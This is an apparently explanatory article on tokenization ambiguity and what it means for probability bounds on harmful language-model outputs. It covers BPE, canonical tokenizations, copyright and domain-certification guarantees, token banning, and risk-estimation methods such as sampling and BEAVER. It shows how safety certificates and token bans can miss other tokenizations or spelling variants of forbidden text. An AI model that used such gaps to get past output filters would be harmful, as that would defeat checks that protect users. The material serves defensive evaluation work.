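# Tokenization ambiguity and probability bounds on language model outputs

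## How one text comes to have many token sequences

A large language model generates text by sampling from probabilities it computes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, and the model assigns probabilities to sequences of these tokens. The same text can usually be split in a great many ways, and each resulting sequence has its own probability. This is called tokenization ambiguity, and it matters when calculating how likely a model is to produce a particular text. For example, a developer may want to show that a model will output a certain set of weapon instructions with a probability below one in a billion. If the developer computes that probability from a single sequence, the result leaves out the probability of all the other sequences that produce the same instructions.

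### Tokens, encoding and decoding

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*).

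The encoding map, τ, turns a text into a token sequence, and the decoding map, κ, turns a token sequence into a text, usually by joining the tokens' text end to end. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, require that decoding undo encoding, so that κ(τ(x)) = x for every text x. But encoding need not undo decoding, because many token sequences can decode to the same text and the encoder, which follows fixed rules, returns only one of them.

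Any token sequence that decodes to a text is a tokenization of that text. The canonical tokenization is the one the model's tokenizer produces, and all others are non-canonical. In *LangMAP*, Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction and point out that which tokenization is canonical depends on the encoding rule as well as the vocabulary. If the vocabulary stayed the same but the rule changed, say to choosing the shortest possible sequence, a different tokenization would be canonical.

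### Byte-pair encoding on one word

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The tokenizer's builders start with a vocabulary of single characters and a body of sample text. They count all adjacent pairs of tokens in the text, merge the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary and record the merge as a rule. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and repeatedly applies the earliest rule in the list that fits, until none does.

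Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of a word. The first four rules learned from this dictionary are enough to encode "lower", a word it does not contain:

| Merge rule | Sequence after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | l o w e r · |
| r + · → r· | l o w e r· |
| l + o → lo | lo w e r· |
| lo + w → low | low e r· |
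| e + r· → er· | low er· |

The canonical tokenization of "lower" is therefore [low, er·]. But the vocabulary also contains every character and every intermediate merge. The first half of the word can be tokenized as [low], [lo, w] or [l, o, w], and the second half as [er·], [e, r·] or [e, r, ·]. Combining the three options for each half gives nine tokenizations of the word after only four merges.

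The order of the merge rules determines which tokenization is canonical, regardless of meaning. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German *Rathaus*, "city hall", a compound of *Rat* and *Haus*. A BPE tokenizer trained mostly on English text has an early rule that merges *t* and *h*. That rule joins the *t* of *Rat* to the *h* of *haus*, so the encoder can never return [Rat, haus], even if both pieces are in the vocabulary.

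In practice, tokenizers run BPE as one of several stages. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes these stages for a group of recent models that includes Qwen3, gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The tokenizer first picks out special strings, such as those that mark who is speaking in a chat. A normalizer may then rewrite some characters into a standard form. Next, a pre-tokenizer splits the text into words, runs of digits, punctuation and white space, and BPE runs on the bytes of each piece separately. BPE never merges across pieces, so the pre-tokenizer's splits also help determine which token sequence is canonical.

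### How many tokenizations a text has

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted tokenizations under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. Its tokenizer encodes the word "Tokens" as [Tok, ens], while [Tok, en, s] decodes to the same word. In all they found 52 tokenizations of it. (Six letters leave five places to cut, hence at most 2⁵ = 32 ways of cutting, so the count must take in something besides the letters, probably the mark for a preceding space.)

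The number of possible tokenizations multiplies as a text grows. If two consecutive words have 52 tokenizations each, the pair has at least 2,704. Geh and colleagues report more than 10²⁶⁷ for the one-paragraph abstract of their own paper, about as many as 887 independent yes-or-no decisions on where to cut would produce. That is too many to list, but a compact graph can represent them all.

The number of possible token sequences also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and several other languages almost into single characters. Text in these languages can be split little further, so it has few alternative token sequences.

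### Testing whether a sequence is canonical

The round-trip test checks whether a token sequence v is canonical by decoding it to text, encoding that text again, and comparing the result with v. The sequence is canonical exactly when τ(κ(v)) = v.

The outcome can be unintuitive, so it is safer to run the test than to guess from how a sequence looks. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer returns [th, e] as [the] but [Th, ing] as [T, hing]. An encoder that always took the longest available chunk from the left would never begin with T when it could take Th, so BPE is not a longest-match rule. It also does not always find the shortest sequence, since it turns the two tokens [Th, inging] into the three tokens [T, hing, ing].

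One detail that can spoil the test in practice is how much text it covers. Zhang and Cao describe a request that ends in "pipe" and then receives "line", which the encoder joins into the single token "pipeline". If a prompt ends in "pipe" and the model's response is "line", each part passes the test alone, but the combined text fails. Context matters within a response too. Under GPT-2's rules, two separate line-break tokens after "Hi," are canonical if another word follows them but non-canonical if the text ends there, because the encoder then returns one token for the double break. Anyone who reports a result should state which stretch of text they tested.

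Software can also introduce errors into a round-trip test. Vieira and colleagues ran the test on raw bytes because common libraries silently replace or drop bytes that do not form a complete character. With those libraries, a token sequence that stops partway through an emoji would decode to a substitute symbol and fail the test because of the substitution. Different programs for the same tokenizer also occasionally disagree. Zhang and Cao compared one fast encoder with the standard implementation on 41.8 billion encodings and found 558 mismatches, nearly all of which they traced to rare characters. Another program, which reuses earlier tokens without checking where they join the new ones, returned wrong tokens for 78 of 279 requests. A round-trip test should therefore use the model's reference encoder.

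A normalizer breaks the rule that decoding undoes encoding. If a model writes an accented letter in a form that the normalizer would rewrite, encoding that text yields tokens for the rewritten version. The text as the model wrote it therefore has no canonical tokenization.

### From the probability of a sequence to the probability of a text

A language model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, together with a probability that the output ends. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is the product of these steps:

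$$p(v) = p(\text{end} \mid v_1, \dots, v_m) \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$$

If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on the prompt's tokens. Vieira and colleagues include the factor for ending, so their product is the probability that the model outputs this sequence and then stops. Geh and colleagues leave out that factor, so their product is the probability that the output begins with this sequence.

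Two quantities follow for a text x. The canonical score is the probability of its canonical tokenization:

$$p(\tau(x))$$

The string probability, also called the marginal, is the probability that the model outputs the text by any route. It adds up all the tokenizations:

$$P(x) = \sum_{v:\ \kappa(v) = x} p(v)$$

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a small vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The text "cab" then has four tokenizations: [cab], [ca, b], [c, ab] and [c, a, b]. Suppose that [cab] is canonical and that a model gives the four the invented probabilities 0.020, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005, in that order. The canonical score is 0.020, and the string probability is the sum of all four, 0.0245. The canonical share is the canonical score divided by the string probability, or about 82 percent here.

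The canonical score is one term of a sum whose terms are never negative, so it is a lower bound on the string probability. If the canonical score is one in a billion, the model outputs the text with a probability of at least one in a billion, but the score gives no upper bound. Chirkova and colleagues describe the usual practice as scoring only the default tokenization and treating the result as the probability of the text, which implicitly assumes that the other tokenizations contribute a negligible amount. This assumption causes little error for much ordinary English, but it fails badly for some texts.

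Vieira and colleagues observe that the canonical scores of all possible texts can add up to less than one. Their sum, called the canonicality rate, Z, is the probability that a whole sequence sampled from the model is canonical.

### Why the other sequences keep some probability

Developers train most models on text that a tokenizer has already encoded, so the training data contain canonical sequences and practically nothing else. One might expect such a model to give all other sequences a probability of zero. The last step of the computation rules this out. For each token i in the vocabulary the model computes a score zᵢ, which may be any real number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

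$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every token sequence. Training on canonical sequences lowers the probability of noncanonical ones, often greatly, but never to zero. Vieira and colleagues note that canonical sequences make up an exponentially shrinking fraction of all token sequences as the permitted length grows. Some sampling programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero. These zeros depend on the sampling settings, so a probability computed under one setting may not hold under another.

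### Models trained on varied tokenizations

Some developers deliberately train a model on non-canonical sequences. In subword regularization, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, the training program picks a random tokenization of each sentence instead of always using the same one. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) achieves a similar effect within BPE. During training, the encoder skips each possible merge with a set probability, usually 0.1, so "unrelated" may become [un, rel, ated] one time and [un, relat, ed] the next. A probability of 0 gives ordinary BPE, and a probability of 1 leaves single characters. After training, the encoder goes back to ordinary BPE. The method was meant to improve machine translation, and it did so in most of the paper's tests.

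Such training should move probability towards non-canonical sequences, as Geh and colleagues remark. Steger and colleagues provide direct evidence from a small model of 50 million parameters, which they trained once on canonical sequences and once on sequences with random extra splits. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so a lower figure means a more probable text. On text with one extra split for every two canonical tokens, training with random splits reduced perplexity from 474.72 to 30.28. On canonical text, it raised perplexity from 29.77 to 53.06. At those averages, the canonical score of a hundred-token text falls by a factor of about 10²⁵. Part of the fall may come from the model fitting English less well, and the perplexities alone don't show how much is due to that and how much to probability moving to other tokenizations of the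 same text. Still, a very low canonical score from a model trained this way is weak evidence that the text itself is rare.

The shift may not be visible in typical outputs. Provilkov and colleagues found that translations from their specially trained models were about as long, in tokens, as those from ordinary models. They attribute this to beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidates and so favours frequent tokens. Random sampling follows the model's probabilities more closely, and claims about rare outputs usually concern random sampling.

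Some large models also train on varied tokenization, to a limited extent. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model's tokenizer has tokens that combine a punctuation mark with a line break. A prompt that ends on the punctuation mark alone would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model, so the developers randomly split some of these tokens during training. Ghosh and Jyothi write that current models train "almost exclusively" on canonical sequences, and the split tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training are an exception.

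## Deciding whether a probability claim is about text or about tokens

A probability claim is about an event, which is a set of possible outcomes. A language model's outcomes are token sequences, so the first thing to check about a claim that a model outputs certain instructions with a probability below one in a billion is which token sequences it covers. The claim is about text if it covers every tokenization of the text. If it covers only some of them, it is about tokens, and the probability that the model outputs the text may be higher than the stated bound.

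### Four kinds of event

Claims about harmful output usually concern one of four events: the response is exactly a given text, it begins with a given phrase, it contains the phrase anywhere, or an oracle labels it harmful. An oracle is a fixed test that labels each response harmful or harmless. Each event has a version defined only by particular tokens, which is easy to compute but leaves out some token sequences that belong to the event. The table illustrates this with the small vocabulary of Chirkova and colleagues, which has the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab.

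| Event | Token version | Sequences it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The response is exactly "cab" | The sequence is [cab] | [ca, b], [c, ab], [c, a, b] |
| The response begins with "ca" | The first token is [ca] | Those that start with [cab], [c, a] or [c, ab] |
| The response contains "ab" | The token [ab] occurs | Those with [cab], [ca, b] or [a, b] |
| An oracle flags any response with "cab" in it | The token [cab] occurs | Those that spell "cab" with smaller tokens |

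The second row is easy to get wrong. The sequence [cab] begins with the text "ca", but its first token is not [ca]. Adding up the probabilities of a phrase's tokenizations therefore doesn't fully account for how often a response begins with that phrase. A later section gives the full method.

Oracles need a separate check because some may label two tokenizations of the same text differently. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. They define harm as a set of token sequences and require that every continuation of a harmful partial response is also harmful. They suggest a list of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier or human moderators as possible oracles. Moderators read text, so they would give [cab] and [c, a, b] the same label. A list that contains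 only the token [cab] would flag the first but not the second. A classifier treats them alike if it receives the decoded text, but may not if it receives the model's own tokens. Anyone with access to the oracle can test this by submitting several tokenizations of one text and comparing the labels.

The text versions of the four events are nested. A response that is exactly a certain text also begins with it, and a response that begins with it also contains it. If the oracle flags every response that contains the text, then

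$$P(\text{is exactly}) \le P(\text{begins with}) \le P(\text{contains}) \le P(\text{harmful})$$

A lower bound on any of these is also a lower bound on everything to its right, and an upper bound is also an upper bound on everything to its left. Neither bound necessarily holds in the opposite direction. For example, if a developer proves that a model outputs one exact set of weapon instructions with a probability below one in a billion, the proof does not cover the same instructions with a comma moved or a greeting in front.

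### What a canonical score can prove

For a single exact text, the canonical score is a lower bound on the string probability, because it is one term of a sum with no negative terms:

$$P(x) = p(\tau(x)) + \sum_{\substack{v:\ \kappa(v)=x \\ v \ne \tau(x)}} p(v) \ \ge\ p(\tau(x))$$

The probability of a string x is strictly larger than that of its tokenization τ(x) if x has more than one tokenization and the sampling settings give each a nonzero probability. The proof requires τ(x) to decode to x. If a normalizer changes x before encoding, the resulting score is for a different text and is not a bound on P(x) in either direction.

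A lower bound is enough for a researcher who wants to prove that a model reproduces a memorized passage, or for a developer who wants to prove that a particular refusal is common. To show that a text is rarer than some threshold, one also needs a limit on the rest of the sum. The canonicality rate, Z, gives a crude one. All non-canonical sequences together have probability 1 − Z, so

$$P(x) \le p(\tau(x)) + (1 - Z)$$

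To support a one-in-a-billion claim this way, a developer would have to show that the model produces non-canonical output less than once in a billion responses, which may be harder than proving the original claim.

This example shows how a claim can hold for the tokens but fail for the text. It uses the same vocabulary and the text "cab", whose canonical tokenization is [cab]. Suppose the response always ends once the model has written "cab", so the factor for ending is 1. The first token is cab with probability 0.0010, ca with probability 0.0004 and c with probability 0.002. After ca, the next token is b with probability 0.05. After c, it is ab with probability 0.02 or a with probability 0.01. After c and then a, it is b with probability 0.1.

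| Tokenization | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.0010 | 0.001000 |
| [ca, b] | 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.000020 |
| [c, ab] | 0.002 × 0.02 | 0.000040 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| Sum | | 0.001062 |

The canonical tokenization of "cab" has a score of 0.0010 and the string has a probability of 0.001062, so the canonical tokenization accounts for about 94 percent of the string's probability. The claim that the probability of "cab" is below 0.00105 is true of the canonical tokenization but false of the text. It fails for the text because the threshold is only 5 percent above the canonical score, while the string probability is about 6 percent above it. With a threshold of 0.002, the claim would be true of both.

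### Ceilings and ratio bounds

Some methods change how the model generates output and come with a proven guarantee about everything it can produce, instead of computing the probability of a particular text. The form of the guarantee determines whether it applies to text.

One form is a ceiling on the probability of each sequence, p(v) ≤ ε for every v in some set. In the example, all four tokenizations of "cab" have probabilities below 0.00105, but the probability of the text is above 0.00105. The ceiling only limits the text's probability to ε times the number of its tokenizations, here 0.0042. For the one-paragraph abstract with more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations, even a ceiling of one in a billion gives a limit far above 1, so it rules out nothing.

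The other form compares the model with a reference model q. Suppose that for every token sequence v, with the same k throughout,

$$p(v) \le 2^k\, q(v)$$

Adding this inequality over any set of sequences gives the same inequality for the set. If the set consists of all tokenizations of a text x, the result is

$$P(x) \le 2^k\, Q(x)$$

where Q(x) is the string probability under the reference model. The number k is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the allowance. Decoding turns many sequences into one text, but it does so identically for both models, so it cannot increase the largest ratio between them. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a general result that applying the same function to two random outputs never makes their distributions easier to tell apart. An oracle's labels are also a function of the output, so the same bound applies to the probability of a harmful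 label.

The right-hand side has to use the reference model's string probability. Suppose a reference model gives each tokenization of "cab" exactly half the probability in the table, so that k = 1. Its string probability is 0.000531, and doubling that gives 0.001062, which is correct. Using its canonical score of 0.0005 instead repeats the original mistake, because doubling that gives 0.0010, which is less than the true probability.

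### Near-access-free copyright protection

Researchers on copyright have developed ratio bounds in some detail. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. For each work C they take a "safe" model that never had access to C. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its output distribution stays within k bits of the safe model's. When they measure the distance by the largest log ratio, they obtain for any event E, with both models given the same prompt,

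$$p(E) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(E)$$

If the event is "the response is substantially similar to C", it includes every tokenization of every similar text, so a bound on its probability is a guarantee about text.

Vyas and colleagues use the data-processing argument for images. A diffusion model generates an image through a series of noisy intermediate images, and many of these paths can end in the same image. In their experiment the bound on paths was about 501 bits, and they point out that it also applies to the finished images. They add in a footnote that the issue does not arise for language models, because there the whole path is the output. This is correct if the output is the token sequence, but a user receives text, and the different tokenizations of a text correspond to the different paths that end in one image. The data-processing argument is therefore needed for language models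 too, and it works equally well there, so the guarantee also holds for text.

One of the algorithms draws a response, computes the log ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under each safe model, and draws again if any ratio exceeds a threshold. The program must compute these ratios for the tokens the model drew. If it first decodes the response and encodes it again, it checks the canonical tokenization instead, and a non-canonical sequence with a much larger ratio could pass.

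When the allowance accumulates token by token, it also depends on how many tokens encode the text. Vyas and colleagues trained two models on separate parts of a web text collection and combined their predictions at each token. For models with 350 million parameters, the bound averaged 0.228 bits per token. Suppose, as a simplification, that 0.228 bits were a firm limit at every token. The allowance for a 400-byte text would then be a factor of 2²²·⁸ with a canonical tokenization of 100 tokens, and 2⁹¹·² with one token per byte. Both sequences decode to the same text, so a single factor for the text has to be the larger one.

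A fixed budget for the whole response avoids this. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mixes the predictions of a capable "risky" model with those of a safe model trained on openly licensed text. It allows k bits per step on average and at most K = k × T bits in total, where T is the maximum number of tokens. Every sequence has the same K, so the guarantee carries over to text. A second version generates bytes, using next-byte probabilities that sum over the valid tokenizations of the text so far. Its guarantee applies to text directly because its output is already text. The two versions should be compared by K, because the experiments used limits of 200 tokens and 800 bytes, which give the byte version four times the total budget at the same k.

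The measure of distance also matters for rare texts. The main method of He and colleagues limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio rather than the largest. The data-processing inequality holds for this measure too, but a limit on an average barely constrains the probability of a rare text. With their smallest setting, k = 0.1, the limit for 200 tokens is 20 bits. If the safe model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a model could output that passage 2 percent of the time and stay within the limit, since 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. A limit of 20 bits on the largest ratio would keep the probability below 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. Vyas and colleagues derive an event bound from the average, but they must assume that the log ratio is rarely far from its mean, and they add the probability of such a deviation to the bound. A bound of one in a billion would therefore require that probability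 to be below one in a billion too. He and colleagues also offer a version that limits the largest ratio, which in their tests gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

Even the strict form is only as strong as the reference model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will comply, so the bound allows the protected model to comply too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not against a series of prompts. Turning a near-access-free guarantee into a limit such as one in a billion therefore also requires an upper bound on the safe model's string probability for the prompt in question.

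### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, aim to keep a specialized chatbot on its topic whatever the prompt. They define a set of forbidden responses as token sequences, and call a model ε-domain-certified if no sequence in the set has a probability above ε under any prompt. This bounds the probability of each sequence separately. They note that bounding the probability of the whole set would require adding up the individual bounds, which is impractical because the set is exponentially large. They use the highest bound instead, and estimate it from a finite dataset of off-topic responses.

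In their example, a deployer handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from the forbidden dataset per year, so they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second is roughly 315 million a year, so a single sequence with that probability would appear about once in three years. If a thousand sequences each had that probability, forbidden responses would appear about 315 times a year. These sequences could be a thousand different texts or a thousand tokenizations of one text.

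The method that produces the certificates, called VALID, allows a more precise analysis because each sequence gets its own ceiling. It uses a general model L and a small guide model G, trained only on on-topic text, which never sees the prompt. L proposes a response y of N tokens. The system accepts it if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid \text{prompt})}{G(y)} \le kN$$

and otherwise tries again, up to T times, before it abstains. An accepted response therefore had a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ G(y) on each attempt. Over T attempts, the complete system M satisfies, for every prompt,

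$$M(y \mid \text{prompt}) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

This bound differs from a ratio bound because its factor depends on the number of tokens. Tokenizations of different lengths therefore have different factors, even when they spell the same text. On medical questions, Emde and colleagues found that k = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic responses. At that value, each additional token multiplies the allowance by about 41. The next table applies the bound to "cab" with this k, T = 1, and a guide model that gives the four tokenizations their probabilities from the earlier example.

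| Tokenization | Tokens | Guide probability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 1 | 0.001000 | 0.0408 |
| [ca, b] | 2 | 0.000020 | 0.0333 |
| [c, ab] | 2 | 0.000040 | 0.0665 |
| [c, a, b] | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.1357 |
| Sum | | 0.001062 | 0.2763 |

The tokenization with the lowest probability under the guide model has the highest ceiling. The canonical tokenization accounts for 94 percent of the guide model's probability for the text but only 15 percent of the text's total ceiling, so the ceiling for the text is nearly seven times the canonical one. These ceilings are only proven upper bounds, and the true probabilities may be far lower. In general, a tokenization with one more token than another has a higher ceiling unless its probability under the guide model is less than 1/41 of the shorter one's.

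Emde and colleagues had a good reason to include the length. If L gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the ratio doubles with every token and reaches 2¹⁰⁰ after a hundred. A fixed threshold would reject long answers however relevant they were. But the length need not be in tokens. If the system instead accepts a response when the log ratio is at most k times its length in bytes, B, every tokenization of a text x has the same factor. Adding them up gives

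$$P_M(x) \le 2^{kB} \cdot T \cdot P_G(x)$$

where P_M and P_G are the string probabilities under the complete system and the guide model. The value of k would have to be chosen afresh for bytes, and a claim about a set of texts would still have to add up their bounds.

Each published certificate covers a single token sequence. In each of the three subject areas Emde and colleagues tested, 95 percent of off-topic samples had ceilings below 10⁻¹⁰ at settings that wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic samples. The samples were texts from existing datasets, presumably in canonical tokenization, so the figures do not include ceilings for other tokenizations of the same texts.

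### Why banning tokens does not ban a word

A developer may try to avoid the calculation by making a word impossible. Many systems let users lower the scores of chosen tokens so far that the model almost never selects them. In the "cab" example, banning the token cab leaves the other three tokenizations, so the model still writes "cab" with a probability of about 0.000062, or 6 percent of the original figure. Banning the tokens cab, ab and b would remove the word completely, because every tokenization of "cab" ends in one of them, but it would also remove every other text that contains the letter b.

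The same problem occurs with real vocabularies. In *Antislop*, a study of how to suppress overused phrases, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may encode as [cat, atonic]. Banning the first token also blocks every other word whose tokenization begins with "cat". When the researchers banned tokens to suppress 8,000 words and phrases, the model's writing became repetitive and incoherent, and its quality score fell to 28 out of 100.

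Their alternative searches the response text for banned words and phrases after each new token. If it finds one, it returns to the token where the match began, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Because it matches text, it can catch a word however the model tokenized it. In a test with 1,000 outputs, it removed every banned pattern without reducing writing quality, though such backtracking slowed generation by 69 to 96 percent. The method does not by itself prove that a word has probability zero, because if the model selects the same token again despite the penalty, the method lets the phrase through to avoid an endless loop.

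Even a strict ban on a string blocks only responses that contain it. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models still produced banned words with small spelling changes, or related forms of those words. An oracle that judges meaning may flag responses containing these variants, so banning the string does not limit how often the oracle labels a response harmful.

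## Checking published risk estimates for the gap

A published estimate can leave out non-canonical outputs if the method scores only the tokens that the tokenizer gives for a text, or if its oracle depends on particular tokens instead of the text they spell. Methods that generate responses with the model and then judge the decoded text avoid both problems. The table compares the main published methods.

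| Method | What it returns | Does it include non-canonical outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a confidence interval | Limits that hold with a stated confidence | Yes, if the oracle reads decoded text |
| Tree search with two-sided bounds | Sound lower and upper bounds | Yes, or it leaves them in the gap between the bounds |
| Tree search for harmful responses only | A sound lower bound | Only those the search reaches |
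| Importance sampling | An estimate | Yes, if the program reweights the original tokens |
| Weighted Ensemble | An estimate | Yes, if the program continues from the original tokens |
| Single-target estimation | An estimate for one token | No |
| Extraction probability | The probability of one token sequence | No |

### Sampling with Clopper–Pearson intervals

The simplest method is to sample n responses to a fixed prompt and count the x responses that the oracle labels harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, turns this count into limits on the true probability. For a confidence of 1 − α, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U are the solutions of

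$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

If the true probability were p_L, a count of x or more would occur with probability only α/2. If it were p_U, a count of x or less would. When no response is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit has a simple form:

$$p_U = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

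For 10,000 harmless responses and 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1 − 0.025^(1/10,000), or about 0.00037. The data are consistent with a rate as high as one harmful response in 2,700. To lower the limit to one in a billion, a developer would need about 3.7 billion responses, all of them harmless.

This method has no tokenization gap if the oracle reads decoded text, because the model samples each tokenization in proportion to its probability and the oracle gives every tokenization of a text the same label. The method also works for a model that returns only text, since the researcher doesn't need to see the tokens. However, a token limit on responses still affects the event. A response split into more tokens reaches a 16-token limit after less text, so a harmful phrase that fits in its canonical tokenization may not fit in others.

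Sampling's main weakness is the number of responses it needs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of the requests. Even 10,000 responses leave a wide interval. If ten of them are harmful, the 95 percent interval for the probability of a harmful response runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018.

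For one prompt and model, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling favour likely tokens, and four at a temperature of 1.0. The limits jumped each time a harmful response appeared. The stated confidence is guaranteed only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance, rather than stopping as soon as the upper limit looks low enough.

### BEAVER's two-sided bounds

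Sampling draws the same common responses repeatedly. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead explores the tree of possible responses and adds up their exact probabilities. The resulting bounds are sound for the tested model, oracle and tokenized prompt.

BEAVER stores the explored responses in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a node is the product of the model's token probabilities along the path to it. The leaves of the tree form the frontier. Some leaves are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If it is a complete response, the oracle labels it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the next-token probabilities and adds a leaf for each possible token.

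Wadhwa and colleagues bound P, the probability that a response is acceptable, so a low upper bound means a dangerous prompt. If S, V and U are the total probabilities of the satisfying, violating and unresolved leaves, then

$$S \le P \le S + U = 1 - V$$

The probability of a violation lies between V and V + U.

In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the oracle rejects any response with a dangerous command such as "rm", which deletes files. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER finds three acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58 and one violation with a probability of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved, so P, the probability of an acceptable response, lies between 0.58 and 0.91, and the probability of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42.

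Real vocabularies are too large to keep every leaf. In the main experiments, BEAVER kept at most 500 next tokens at each step and dropped the least likely tokens once the others accounted for 99 percent of the probability. It also kept at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. It added the probability of everything it dropped, M, to the upper bound:

$$S \le P \le S + U + M$$

The dropped responses might all be acceptable or all be violations, and the bounds allow for both. A token that starts a non-canonical split is often improbable, so BEAVER may never explore that branch, but it does not treat the branch's probability as zero.

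Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations. One oracle checked for real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Another checked for insecure code, and the third used a toxicity classifier. They called a prompt risky if its upper bound on P was below 0.9, which proves that a violation is more than 10 percent likely. They called it safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and open otherwise.

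The comparison method sampled responses and added each distinct response's exact probability to the bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts, with 4.4 times fewer model runs. On insecure code, it certified risk in 1.2 times as many, with 1.5 times fewer runs. On email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed about 13 times as many runs. BEAVER's advantage is therefore largest where violations take many forms and small where a few short responses hold most of the probability.

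### What BEAVER's bounds say about text

The trie can branch on any token, so every tokenization of a text has its own path. If the oracle depends only on the decoded response, it gives all these paths the same label, and P includes every tokenization of every acceptable text. The soundness proof holds even if the model produces non-canonical tokenizations.

The toxicity oracle reports a violation if any prefix of the response scores at least 0.5 for toxicity, and BEAVER checks the prefix after each token. If the model writes "hello" as [hell, o], the classifier scores "hell" on its own, which it doesn't do when the word is one token. So two tokenizations of the same text can get different labels, even though the classifier takes text as input. The bounds remain sound for the event as BEAVER checks it, but that event depends partly on where the tokens end. An oracle that checked every character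 prefix, or only the finished response, would remove this dependence.

Tokenization also affects when BEAVER stops, because it stops once no unresolved token sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.01, spread evenly over 20 tokenizations. Each tokenization has a probability of 0.0005, so with a tolerance of 0.001 BEAVER may leave all of them unresolved, even though the text's probability is ten times the tolerance. BEAVER can't simply merge the unfinished paths that spell the same text, because the model may continue differently from each one.

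Different wordings cause the same problem, probably on a larger scale. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and selected chains of reasoning that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. They could certify the answer as safe for 45 of 103 chains from one model but only one of 301 from the other. The refusals took many forms, each too improbable for BEAVER to resolve.

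A lower tolerance helps, but the cost rises quickly. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 300 insecure-code prompts:

| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average gap between bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

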